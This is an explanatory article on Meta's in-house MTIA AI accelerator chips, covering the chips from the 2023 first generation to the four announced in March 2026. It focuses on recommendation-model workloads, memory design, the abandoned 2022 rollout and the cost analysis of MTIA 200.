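# Meta's MTIA AI chips, from the first generation of 2023 to the four announced in March 2026

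## What is MTIA, and why does Meta design its own AI chips?

MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator) is a family of chips that Meta designs for its own data centres. An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models, which an ordinary processor does too slowly. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose products that come mainly from Nvidia and AMD. MTIA chips are more specialised because Meta designs them around its own models. Cherney (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips*, that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips and the American company Broadcom helps with parts of the design. The first MTIA chips ran the models that choose posts and advertisements for each user. The latest designs are meant for generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures.

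Rijo's *Explaining MTIA* (2026) points out that Meta does not sell the chips to anyone else, and Meta describes them as serving posts and ads on its own apps. Outside customers might eventually be able to use them. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that the company was exploring the sale of AI computing power, according to Dina's *Zuckerberg* (2026). The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a plan to sell spare capacity was still in development and might change. Meta would be renting out time on its machines rather than selling the chips, and it could run such a business entirely on GPUs.

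### The six generations

Meta has announced six generations of MTIA chips: the first in May 2023, the second in April 2024, and the other four together on 11 March 2026. The March 2026 announcement, Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), uses new names for the two older chips.

| Present name | Former name | Announced | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | MTIA 1, or v1 | 2023 | Running recommendation models |
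| MTIA 200 | MTIA 2i, or v2 | 2024 | Running recommendation models |
| MTIA 300 | none | 2026 | Training recommendation models |
| MTIA 400 | none | 2026 | Generative AI in general, and recommendation models |
| MTIA 450 | none | 2026 | Running generative models |
| MTIA 500 | none | 2026 | Running generative models |

Model numbers such as MTIA 300 identify the chips more reliably than phrases such as "third generation", which sources apply to different chips. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers on the software that moves data between these chips, calls MTIA 300 the third generation. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Spanish, uses the phrase for MTIA 450. Code names add to the confusion. The Gestión story calls MTIA 450 "Arke" and MTIA 500 "Astrid", while The Standard's *Meta to put AI chip into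 production in September* (2026) calls one of the four chips announced in March 2026 "Iris".

### Four kinds of AI work

The table mixes two distinctions. The first is between training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by processing large amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer a request. The second is between recommendation models, which estimate how likely a person is to watch a video or click on an ad, and generative models, which produce something new. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*, the 2025 paper on MTIA 200 by Coburn, Tang and colleagues, uses both distinctions to divide Meta's AI work into four categories.

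The four workloads place different demands on the hardware. Recommendation inference has to return an answer quickly and needs enough memory to hold very large models. Recommendation training is limited by communication among hundreds of accelerators, whereas large language models need enormous arithmetic throughput, according to Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) in *MTIA 300*. For generative inference, Meta says the speed of the chip's main memory matters most.

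A chip that is good value for one of these jobs can therefore be poor value for another. Meta began with recommendation inference, which still made up most of its inference work when Coburn and colleagues wrote their paper. It then added recommendation training, and is now moving to generative inference. The fourth category, training large generative models, has been the hardest. Cherney wrote in March 2026 that Meta had long wanted to make a chip for it but had struggled to do so.

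### One request for a feed

When a user opens Instagram, millions of posts and videos could fill the screen. No model good enough to rank them well could score them all in time, so Meta uses a funnel of models. Coburn and colleagues give rough counts for this funnel.

A retrieval model first scores about a million candidates roughly, using little computation, and passes on 10,000 to 100,000 of them. An early-stage ranking model uses about ten times as much arithmetic per candidate and keeps a few hundred. A late-stage ranking model scores those most thoroughly, and the user sees its top results. Ads go through a similar funnel, which according to Rijo starts from tens of millions of candidates.

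Narrowing the candidates before late-stage ranking saves a lot of computation. Late-stage models need between 200 million and 2 billion operations per candidate, so even the lightest would need 200 trillion operations to rank a million candidates for one request, compared with 20 billion to rank a hundred. The stages also have different bottlenecks. Retrieval can be limited by the links between the accelerator and the server's CPU, while early-stage ranking is usually limited by memory. Late-stage models have grown steadily heavier because Meta has found that more computation at that stage improves the ranking. The heaviest in production is over 60 times as large or complex as the lightest.

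All these models have to turn facts about people and posts into numbers. Some facts, such as a person's age, are already numbers and go straight into a small neural network. Others are labels, such as the ID of a post, and the ID itself carries no useful meaning. For these the model keeps an embedding table, a very long list with one row for each label. Each row holds a short series of numbers that the model learned in training. To score a video for our user, the model looks up the video's row and the rows for other labels that describe the user and the post. It combines these rows, adds the small network's output, and passes everything to a final network that produces the score.

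A hypothetical table with a billion rows, 64 numbers per row and two bytes per number would take up 128 gigabytes (GB). Meta's ordinary ranking models take up 100 to 300 GB, about 90% of which is embeddings, according to Coburn and colleagues. Krishnamurthy and Bland report that embeddings make up over 99% of the parameters in some models. A newer design called HSTU, which treats a user's history as a sequence much as a language model treats a sentence, needs one to two terabytes. Each request reads only a small fraction of this data. The lookups involve little arithmetic, but the rows are scattered across the whole table, so the memory has to be large and deliver many small pieces quickly.

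### What limits an accelerator

An accelerator's performance depends on how fast it can calculate and how fast it can fetch data from memory. Calculation speed is usually given in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). The speed of fetching data, called memory bandwidth, is given in gigabytes or terabytes per second. Whichever is slower for a given job determines how long the job takes.

A hypothetical chip performs 100 trillion operations and reads one terabyte of data per second. It runs a model with one billion two-byte parameters, using each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. Reading the parameters takes 2 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.02 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time, waiting for data. Doubling the chip's bandwidth would halve the total time, but doubling its FLOPS would not reduce it.

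The usual remedy is to handle requests in batches, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it many times. With 100 requests in a batch, our chip spends 2 milliseconds on arithmetic, the same time it spends reading parameters, so neither task delays the other. In larger batches, arithmetic becomes the limit. But early requests must wait for later ones, and the intermediate results of a big batch take up fast memory.

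Language models can read a prompt all at once, a stage called prefill, but they produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. The chip has to read the parameters again at every decode step, so memory bandwidth matters a great deal in generative inference. When it announced the first MTIA chip, Meta (2023) observed that memory bandwidth had grown far more slowly than computing speed over several generations of hardware.

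Most of the differences between MTIA generations stem from the choice among three kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the chip itself and is very fast, but it takes up so much silicon that only a little fits. LPDDR, a low-power memory, sits beside the chip and is large, cheap and slow. On MTIA 200, the SRAM delivers data about 13 times as fast as the LPDDR, but the LPDDR holds at least 250 times as much. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is stacked memory in the same package as the processor. It is both large and fast, but it costs more and draws more power. Meta first used HBM in the generation after MTIA 200 and has used it in every generation since.

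Number formats matter nearly as much. A model can store a number in 16 bits (the formats FP16 and BF16), in 8 (INT8, FP8 or MX8) or in 4 (MX4). Using fewer bits reduces the data to fetch and simplifies the arithmetic, but it also rounds numbers more coarsely, which can make the model's answers worse. MTIA 200 is specified to multiply matrices twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16, but Coburn and colleagues found that converting the numbers back and forth cut the speedup to about 1.6 times even on large matrices, and most of Meta's recommendation models stayed with 16 bits.

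A FLOPS figure therefore means little without its number format. Meta's reported 25-fold increase in computing speed from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, for example, compares an 8-bit figure for the older chip with a 4-bit figure for the newer one.

A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that the manufacturer joins to others in one package to make a whole chip. MTIA 300 combines one chiplet for computing with two for networking, alongside its stacks of HBM. Engineers can then replace one chiplet in the design and keep the rest. Thermal design power, or TDP, is the heat in watts that the cooling must be able to remove. It affects how many chips fit in a rack and what they cost to run. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026) puts TDP at 90 watts for MTIA 200 and 1,700 watts for the most advanced chip of the 2026 group.

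### Meta's reasons, and the risk it takes

Meta puts cost first in nearly everything it has published about why it designs its own chips. It measures total cost of ownership, which covers buying the hardware and running it over its life, including power. GPUs have to suit many customers. Meta's view is that GPU makers design mainstream products for the most demanding job, the large-scale training of generative models, and that buyers then use them for everything else, often less economically. A company that designs chips for its own models can leave out what those models do not need.

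Designing a chip is expensive, though, and only a very large buyer can recover the expense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $5,000 over its life compared with a GPU doing the same work. The project breaks even at 200,000 chips, so a company that needs 10,000 would do better to buy GPUs. Meta is plainly large enough to recover the expense, and its engineers reported an average saving of 44% on the models they had moved to MTIA 200. As 杨 reported in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, Yee Jiun Song, the Meta vice president of engineering who speaks for the programme, said in September 2026 that cost becomes critical once a company builds data centres by the gigawatt. Song said a chip that cost about 30% more because it handled both training and inference would be unacceptable.

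Supply is another motive. Coburn and colleagues name "unpredictable GPU supplies" as a risk that Meta wanted to reduce, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) lists less reliance on outside chipmakers among the aims of the new chips. An internal memo from the summer of 2026, quoted in The Standard, includes a complaint that adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". This motive seems weaker than the first, because TSMC makes both Meta's chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and a shortage of its capacity would affect both. Meta still gains a second source of finished accelerators and, presumably, a better bargaining position with its GPU suppliers.

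The third reason is that Meta can design its own chips to fit its workloads, and the cost saving largely depends on that fit. Meta wrote in 2023 that GPUs "were not always optimal" for its recommendation models at the efficiency it needed. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026) reports similar remarks by Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, who said that some of the company's workloads are "very customized to us" and that it had started with ranking and recommendation.

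But designers can only fit a chip to the models they expect. Meta acknowledges that hardware often reaches production two years after the projections behind its design, and that workloads may have "shifted substantially" by then. HSTU, for example, appeared after Meta had frozen the design of MTIA 200. The chip could run it, but Coburn and colleagues concede that some of the new operations did not suit its specialised circuits well and that GPUs would have handled them more easily. The change was larger for MTIA 300, which Meta first optimised for recommendation models before generative AI took off.

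Any accelerator, including a GPU, can be overtaken in this way. The risk is greater for a specialised chip, because the circuits that make it efficient for one kind of model may be of little use for the next, and a company that does not sell its chips has no other customers for them. Meta limits this risk by not trying to run everything on MTIA. Coburn and colleagues say that trying to support every model on MTIA 200 could compromise its design, and that GPUs can run the rest. Meta still buys GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

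## What was the first MTIA chip of 2023, and why was it not widely used?

MTIA 100 is a small, low-power chip for running recommendation models. Meta designed it around 2020 and first described it publicly on 18 May 2023. By then Meta had dropped a plan to install its own inference chip widely in 2022 and had ordered Nvidia GPUs instead, because GPUs were faster and could run more kinds of models. The dropped chip was very probably MTIA 100.

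Until 2022, Meta ran most of its AI work on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, according to Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023). As its models outgrew CPUs, the company, then called Facebook, added small accelerator cards. *First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes servers with six of these cards per CPU. Each card drew about 13 watts and performed 30 to 45 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *Meta Custom Silicon* (Patel and Wong, 2023) identifies the accelerator Meta relied on in this period as Intel's NNP-I, which Meta calls NNPI.

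The models soon outgrew these cards too. Meta engineer Joel Coburn said in a talk quoted by The Next Platform that Meta then turned to GPUs, which had enough computing power but ran real recommendation models inefficiently and were expensive to deploy. Meta wanted a chip with more computing power than the cards and lower running costs than a GPU.

Meta says it designed the chip in 2020, though Patel and Wong write that the company had been developing AI chips since at least 2019. Markings on the chips in Meta's video show that they were packaged in the last week of August 2021, so they were nearly two years old when Meta disclosed the design. Meta's engineers also presented the chip in a paper at ISCA 2023, a computer architecture conference.

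### The chip and its server

TSMC made MTIA 100 in its 7-nanometre process. The chip is about 19 millimetres square, runs at 800 MHz and multiplies matrices at up to 102.4 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in INT8, or half that in FP16. Coburn and colleagues put its power consumption at 25 watts in typical use and 35 watts at most. Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023), the article that disclosed the chip, had given 25 watts as the thermal design power.

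The chip has 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid. Each is a computing block with its own small memory, and all 64 also share a larger pool of SRAM and the LPDDR memory beside the chip.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Local memory | 128 KB in each PE | 400 GB/s in each PE |
| Shared SRAM | 128 MB | 800 GB/s |
| LPDDR5 | 32 to 64 GB | 176 GB/s |

In 2023 Meta wrote that the chip's LPDDR memory could be expanded to 128 GB, but the specifications in Meta (2024) list 64 GB for the same chip. The LPDDR holds the large embedding tables, and the SRAM holds whatever the chip uses most often.

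Each chip needs so little power that Meta could put it on a small plug-in board and fit twelve boards into a server. Switches let the chips exchange data without going through the CPU, so Meta can divide a large model among several of them. Patel and Wong found the arrangement so similar to the older Intel-based servers that they thought of MTIA 100 as a second-generation NNP-I.

The whole server draws 780 watts. The Next Platform calculated its peak performance at 1.58 TOPS per watt, almost the same as the 1.57 of a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. This was respectable for a first attempt, since the H100 was a newer product. But the arithmetic units could reach that peak only if data always arrived in time.

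### How a processing element multiplies matrices

Recommendation models on MTIA 100 spend most of their time in fully connected layers. Each output of such a layer is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. To compute the layer for a batch of posts, the chip multiplies a matrix of inputs, with one row for each post, by a matrix of weights.

Suppose a batch has 32 posts, each described by 1,024 numbers, and the layer has 1,024 outputs. The weights take up 2 MB in a 16-bit format, far more than the 128 KB of memory in one processing element. A programmer could cut the weight matrix into 64 blocks of 128 by 128 numbers and give one 32 KB block to each element.

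Each element has two small processor cores, which use the open RISC-V instruction set, and several circuits that each do one job. Coburn and colleagues describe these circuits as they appear in MTIA 200, which has a larger and faster version of the same element. In our example, the circuits would work as follows.

1. The cores run the program and issue commands. A command processor starts each command as soon as the data it needs is ready.
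2. The fabric interface copies the block of weights and the matching inputs from the SRAM or LPDDR into local memory.
3. If the numbers are in the wrong order, the memory layout unit rearranges them, for example by swapping rows and columns.
4. The dot product engine keeps part of one matrix in its own cache and streams the other past it from local memory, multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. On MTIA 100, each element can do about 500 16-bit multiplications and as many additions in one tick of the clock.
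5. The block covers only 128 of the 1,024 inputs, so these sums are incomplete. The reduction engine stores them and passes them to a neighbouring element, which adds its own. The sums are complete after eight elements.
6. The SIMD engine, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, puts the sums through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It can also convert them to a shorter format.
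7. The fabric interface writes the results back to the SRAM for the next layer.

While the dot product engine works on one block, the fabric interface can fetch another, and the circuits pass data to each other within the element. For embedding tables, the fabric interface collects the scattered rows and the SIMD engine adds them up.

At full speed, the chip does the arithmetic in our example in 1.3 microseconds. Reading the weights from the SRAM takes 2.6 microseconds, and reading them from the LPDDR takes 12. The chip therefore works well only if the weights are already in the SRAM, and even then it would need a batch of about 64 posts to keep its arithmetic units busy.

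Later generations have kept this block. According to Meta, each element of MTIA 300 has a dot product engine, a reduction engine, a data-movement engine and two RISC-V cores. Both cores can process whole rows of numbers at once, whereas only one could in MTIA 100.

### Results on five recommendation models

In its 2023 article Meta compared MTIA 100 with the NNPI card and a GPU on two recommendation models of low complexity, two of medium complexity and one of high complexity. It measured how many trillion operations per second each accelerator achieved per watt (TFLOPS/W) while running the whole model. The results for the heavier of the medium models and the high-complexity model were:

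| Model | NNPI | MTIA 100 | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium complexity | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| High complexity | 0.012 | 0.061 | 0.129 |

MTIA 100 was 21% more efficient than the GPU on the medium model but less than half as efficient on the complex one. MTIA 100's efficiency hardly changed between the two models, while the GPU's more than doubled, presumably because the larger model kept the GPU's many arithmetic units busy.

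Meta reports that MTIA 100 was also the most efficient of the three on the other medium model and on both simple ones. It attributes the results on the simple models to better handling of small matrices and small batches. It says GPUs benefited from much better optimised software on larger matrices, and it expected its own software to catch up. Roman Levenstein, an engineering director at Meta, said the chip could deliver up to twice the performance per watt of a GPU on fully connected layers alone.

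Software was probably only part of the explanation. Even counting the power of the entire server, the chip's 16-bit peak is 0.79 TFLOPS/W, and it reached at most 8% of that on either model. Meta noted that slow memory and slow links between chips held back its workloads, and that communication took a significant part of the running time. Better software can hide some of these delays, but it can't make the memory faster.

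Meta did not name the GPU. Patel and Wong asked around and concluded that it was an older Nvidia model from the Ampere generation. They judged that MTIA 100 would deliver less performance per watt than the GPUs on sale in 2023 in most workloads. Comparing a chip from 2021 with an Ampere GPU was fair, but the results are a poor guide to what Meta should have installed in 2023. However, performance per watt leaves out the purchase price, which might be lower for a chip without Nvidia's profit margin.

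In *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, a summary for the research firm TechInsights, Joshi called the results "mediocre". The chip did best on simpler models, and its weakness on complex ones was the most serious problem because Meta was making its late-stage ranking models steadily heavier.

### The abandoned rollout of 2022

In April 2023, a month before Meta disclosed MTIA 100, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Meta had started using its own inference chip alongside its CPUs. They said that by 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than one built around GPUs, which could also run a wider range of models. Meta cancelled a large-scale rollout of the chip planned for 2022 and, according to one source, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. A Meta spokesperson declined to say whether the company had abandoned the chip.

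Meta was short of computing capacity. Four of Reuters' sources said the shortage was slowing its response to TikTok and to Apple's privacy changes, which had hurt its advertising. GPUs could not relieve the shortage quickly because Meta had to redesign its data centres with liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity. But Meta could use GPUs for training as well as inference, and their software was mature. Meta planned a more ambitious next chip that would also handle both training and inference, to be finished around 2025.

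The April story did not name the cancelled chip, so it could have been MTIA 100 or an earlier design. Reuters reporters Paul and Nellis treated the cancelled chip as MTIA 100 on the day of Meta's disclosure. A later Reuters story, carried in the South China Morning Post's *Meta Platforms to deploy in-house custom chips this year to power AI*, more explicitly describes the 2024 chip as the second generation of the line Meta announced in 2023, and says Meta cancelled the first in 2022. Joshi gives the same history. The abstract of a Meta talk at @Scale, the company's engineering conference, calls MTIA 100 Meta's first silicon for its own AI workloads, which seems to rule out a predecessor.

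The dates do not fit perfectly. If TSMC's chips were packaged in late August 2021, Meta had only four months to discover "by 2021" that they compared badly with GPUs. Reuters' sources may have had the year slightly wrong, or they may have been thinking partly of the NNPI cards, which Intel designed but Facebook ran in its own servers. SemiAnalysis' *Meta's Bizarre AI Infrastructure Choice* also refers to failed 7-nanometre "programs" in the plural. But none of these sources identifies a second inference chip, and the simplest explanation is that there was only one.

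Accounts differ more on how close MTIA 100 came to deployment. Joshi called it "defunct" in 2023, and Çıtak (2026) writes that Meta scrapped an earlier inference chip after it did poorly in small-scale testing. The Decoder reported that Meta was testing the chip in its data centres at the time of the announcement and expected to use it by 2025. That date may be for the chip's successor, which Reuters and Joshi both date to 2025. Meta's 2023 article contains no deployment date, and a Meta spokesperson declined to give one to Paul and Nellis.

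Meta most likely ran some of the chips in its data centres, though far fewer than it had planned. In December 2023, Meta engineers still listed MTIA beside GPUs among the specialised hardware the company was turning to for inference (@Scale, 2023). But Coburn and colleagues call MTIA 100 "experimental" and describe only its successor as "deployed at scale".

### What Meta kept

Patel and Wong saw MTIA 100 largely as a way to develop software, and that was the part of the project that succeeded. Meta's engineers write their models in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework that originated at the company. A new chip is of little use to them if they have to rewrite every model for it.

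Meta built support for MTIA 100 into PyTorch from the start. Engineers could run a model in eager mode, where the chip carries out each operation as the program reaches it, or in graph mode, where a compiler first optimises the whole model. Meta also wrote compilers for the RISC-V cores and a library of hand-tuned kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as an embedding lookup. It created KNYFE, a language that turned a short description of an operation into a kernel.

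MTIA 200 kept the grid of 64 processing elements and could run code written for MTIA 100. According to Meta, engineers were running live traffic on the new chip within days because they had already done most of the integration. The chip went from first finished silicon to production in 16 regions in less than nine months.

Meta replaced parts of the software, moving to the newer compiler tools of PyTorch 2.0 and to Triton, an open-source language for writing kernels for both GPUs and MTIA. It also doubled the SRAM in MTIA 200 and more than tripled its bandwidth.

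## How did the 2024 chip cut the cost of recommendations, and what could it not run?

MTIA 200 cost Meta an average of 44% less than GPUs on the recommendation models the company had moved to it. Meta achieved this with a fairly small chip that keeps its most-used data in a large SRAM and the rest in cheap LPDDR memory. The same design made the chip too slow for large language models, which must read far more data for each token than the SRAM can hold.

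Coburn and colleagues give these specifications for the two chips:

| | MTIA 100 | MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Clock frequency | 800 MHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Matrix arithmetic, 16-bit | 51.2 TFLOPS (FP16) | 177 TFLOPS (FP16 or BF16) |
| Local memory in each PE | 128 KB | 384 KB |
| Shared SRAM | 128 MB | 256 MB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 2.7 TB/s |
| LPDDR5 | 32 to 64 GB | 64 to 128 GB |
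| LPDDR5 bandwidth | 176 GB/s | 204.8 GB/s |
| Thermal design power | 35 W | 85 W |

Meta gave the chip's thermal design power as 90 watts when it announced the chip in April 2024. *Next Gen MTIA*, a presentation by Maddury, Kansal and Wu (2024) at the Hot Chips conference, gives the same figure. Coburn and colleagues give a slightly lower one without explaining why.

The new chip has only 13% more silicon area than the old one, but Meta measured three times the performance on four important models. A complete MTIA 200 system, with twice as many chips as before, handled six times the work and did 1.5 times as much per watt, so it must draw about four times the power.

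Arithmetic throughput and SRAM bandwidth both rose about 3.4-fold from MTIA 100 to MTIA 200, but LPDDR bandwidth rose only 16%. (The paper's text gives the LPDDR increase as about 40%, which does not match its own specifications.) Keeping data in SRAM therefore matters even more on MTIA 200. With 16-bit weights in SRAM, a batch of about 65 posts is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, much as on MTIA 100. With the weights in LPDDR, it takes about 860 posts, compared with 290 on MTIA 100.

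### A large SRAM in place of HBM

Meta left out HBM to save money and power. It expected recommendation models to reuse a small part of their data so often that most reads could come from the chip's SRAM.

The SRAM serves over 95% of memory accesses in a model's dense networks, which are its ordinary neural-network layers. It also serves 40 to 60% of accesses to embedding tables, more than Meta's engineers had expected given that these lookups are scattered across very large tables. Presumably some rows come up far more often than others.

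If all accesses are the same size and happen one after another, a chip that serves 95% of them from SRAM reads about 1.7 TB/s on average, eight times the speed of the LPDDR alone. At 50%, the average is less than 0.4 TB/s, because the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for the LPDDR. MTIA 200 can tolerate the lower speed because embedding lookups take up a shrinking share of the running time as models grow.

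A high hit rate also requires managing the SRAM carefully. Software divides it, in steps of 32 MB, into a scratchpad, whose contents stay until the program replaces them, and a cache, where the hardware decides what to keep.

The scratchpad holds activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. The model overwrites this space repeatedly during a run, so it is always in use. If the hardware pushed activations out of a cache, it would first have to write them to the LPDDR. Weights never change during inference, so the cache can drop them and read them again later.

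An automatic tuning program chooses the split. It first tries to make the scratchpad large enough for all the activations. If they do not fit, it tests whether a smaller batch in the scratchpad runs better than the full batch in the cache. The engineers also fused operations so a processing element could pass results from one step to the next without storing them in the shared SRAM. One fusion made some models up to 15% faster.

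Some layers are too large for these methods. Coburn and colleagues describe one with 109 MB of weights and a batch size of 512. At the chip's peak rates, the arithmetic should take 0.32 milliseconds, but reading the weights from LPDDR should take 0.53 milliseconds. With a larger batch, the activations would not have fit in the SRAM.

Meta loaded the activations into the processing elements first, then sent each piece of the weights to a whole column of elements at once. The chip also fetched the next weights before it needed them. These changes improved latency by 45% and let the chip use over 95% of its LPDDR memory bandwidth, which left little more to gain without faster memory.

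Besides price, LPDDR has an advantage in capacity, which embedding tables need. The chip-analysis site XPU.pub pointed out that MTIA 200 has 2.7 times as much external memory as Nvidia's L40S, a GPU that a buyer might use for the same work.

### Twenty-four chips in a server

An MTIA 200 server has two CPUs. Each connects through a switch to six plug-in modules, and each module carries two MTIA chips, so the server has 24 chips. Meta treats each CPU and its 12 chips as a separate system. According to Coburn and colleagues, a full server performs about as well as Meta's server with eight GPUs, so about three chips match one GPU.

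Meta uses the same open-source server platform, Grand Teton, for these chips and its GPUs. Putting 24 chips in one server spreads the cost of the CPUs, motherboard and network cards. But the chips also share the bandwidth of the CPUs' memory, which can become a bottleneck when all 24 run light models. Each chip's share is only 38 GB/s. Meta's engineers reduced the load by removing unnecessary copies of the input data and halving the size of some inputs.

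A rack holds three servers, with 36 two-chip modules in total. Maddury and colleagues give the thermal design power of each module as 220 watts, which comes to 7.9 kilowatts for all 36. The hardware site ServeTheHome estimated about 16 kilowatts, apparently because it counted 220 watts for each chip.

Small chips also waste less capacity. Suppose a model needs the equivalent of 1.1 GPUs at its busiest in one data centre. Meta would have to reserve two GPUs and leave 45% of their capacity unused even at the peak. With MTIA it could reserve four chips and leave about 18% unused. This helps explain why MTIA 200 did even better against GPUs in production than in tests with recorded traffic. The additional gain in efficiency ranged from 5 to 90%.

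### Fitting the models to the chip

Meta's existing models ran best on GPUs because engineers had spent years optimising them for GPUs. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models, which brings in a significant share of its advertising revenue, at first delivered half as much performance per dollar on MTIA 200 as on a GPU. By the time the model launched eight months later, it delivered 1.8 times as much per dollar as on a GPU.

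Meanwhile other engineers kept changing the model to improve its predictions. It grew from 140 million to 940 million operations per candidate, so the team was optimising a moving target. Four kinds of changes helped:

- The team combined operations that shared the same input, and replaced a sequence of data rearrangements with a single custom kernel.
- It turned down a proposed change that would have tripled the amount of embedding data entering the main network. The activations would no longer have fitted in the SRAM, and throughput fell by 90% in tests. Adding two small layers improved predictions by a similar amount and kept the activations in the SRAM.
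- The model had been copying the user's data for every ad at the start. Delaying the copying until the model compared the user with each ad raised throughput by 17%.
- Two sets of embedding lookups had run as separate jobs, which sometimes delayed the main network. Merging them cut the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 99 to 86 milliseconds, so the chip could handle more requests within the 100-millisecond limit.

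A GPU with HBM would probably have handled the rejected change much better. Meta found a good alternative in this case, but its model designers now have to consider SRAM size when they look for improvements.

Meta could not give hundreds of models this much attention, so its tuning program also chooses batch sizes, sets how long to wait for requests to fill a batch, and splits large models among chips. It chooses a kernel for each layer by looking up similar layers in a database of earlier measurements. This is up to a thousand times faster than testing every option, and the chosen kernels perform within 5% of the best.

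Writing kernels for MTIA 200 was another obstacle, because the software has to schedule the commands to the specialised circuits and manage the local memory itself. On a GPU, thousands of threads each work on individual numbers, and the hardware switches to other threads when some are waiting for data.

*Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that automates much of this by translating kernels written in Triton into commands for MTIA's circuits. Of 16 GPU kernels that Meta moved to the chip, 11 worked without changes and ran fast enough for their purpose. Kernels written in Triton or generated by the compiler now account for half the layers in about 60 types of models. For matrix multiplication, they reach over 80% of the hardware's theoretical limit, about the same as code hand-tuned by experts.

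### The 44% saving

Meta compares MTIA 200 with a GPU by performance per unit of total cost of ownership. If MTIA 200 does twice as much work for the same money, each unit of work costs half as much. A 44% saving means about 1.8 times the work for the same money.

Coburn and colleagues report results for nine models in production. The table adds the saving that each cost result implies.

| Model | Million operations per candidate | Performance per cost (GPU = 1) | Implied saving | Performance per watt (GPU = 1) |
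|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 50% | 1.21 |
| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 34% | 0.91 |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 35% | 0.90 |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 40% | 1.01 |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 52% | 1.20 |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.06 |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.80 |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 41% | 1.02 |
| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 28% | 0.83 |

MTIA 200 was cheaper on all nine models, with savings of 25 to 52%. The two best results came from low-complexity models and the two worst from high-complexity ones, but complexity explains only part of the variation. HC1 did well because it uses little memory and can run in batches of 2,048, and because Meta spent more time optimising it than HC2 or HC4. HC3 is the advertising model described above, although its result here is slightly lower than the 1.8 the paper gives elsewhere.

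The savings in the table average 39%, below the published average of 44%. The published figure may include other models or give more weight to those that use the most hardware, but Coburn and colleagues do not say how they calculated it.

Energy efficiency hardly contributed to the saving. On average, the nine models got almost exactly the same performance per watt on the 2024 chip as on GPUs. Relative to GPUs, every model's performance per dollar was about 1.7 times its performance per watt, which suggests that Meta used a fixed cost and a fixed power figure for each type of server. If so, MTIA servers cost Meta about 40% less per watt than GPU servers, and the saving came from cheaper hardware.

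To check that the lower cost did not come with worse recommendations, Meta converted the same trained model for GPUs and MTIA 200 and split live traffic between them in the same data-centre regions. Its engineers compared advertising revenue, response times, errors and prediction accuracy. MTIA 200 met its performance targets with comparable model quality. This is good evidence that the chip could replace GPUs for these models, but the size of the saving depends on how Meta calculated the costs.

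The paper does not give a formula for total cost or name the GPU. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* says the GPUs were Nvidia's but does not identify the model. The model matters because a newer GPU might do more work for the same money. Meta had also not identified the baseline for its performance results at Hot Chips, so ServeTheHome found them hard to judge.

Coburn and colleagues also do not say whether their figure includes the cost of designing the chip or the months that engineers spent adapting models to it. By March 2026 Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips across its generations, so it could spread these costs over many chips. It said then that the benefits of its newer designs "can offset the resources used for development and deployment", but gave no figures.

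The average also covers only models that Meta chose to launch on MTIA 200. A model that ran poorly on the chip could stay on GPUs and would not lower the average. The 44% is therefore a reasonable estimate of Meta's running-cost savings on suitable models, but probably well above what it would save by moving every recommendation model to the chip.

### Memory errors and other lessons from production

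The LPDDR memory on MTIA 200 slows the chip down because it has no built-in support for error-correcting codes. Servers usually use these codes, which are extra bits, to detect and repair memory bits that occasionally flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. The chip's own memory controller has to do this work instead.

While designing the chip, Meta did not know how often errors would occur. It considered leaving error correction off, since a recommendation is an estimate and a small mistake might not matter. Then it checked 1,700 servers in its data centres and found errors on 24% of them. That was far too many, even though usually only one of a server's 12 modules was affected and only about 2% of all modules had errors.

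Meta's engineers flipped bits in different parts of a model to find out how much harm the errors could do. Some flips did serious damage. For example, changing one bit of the number 1 in the FP16 format can turn it into infinity, which then spreads through later calculations. A flipped bit in an embedding index can make the model look up the wrong row.

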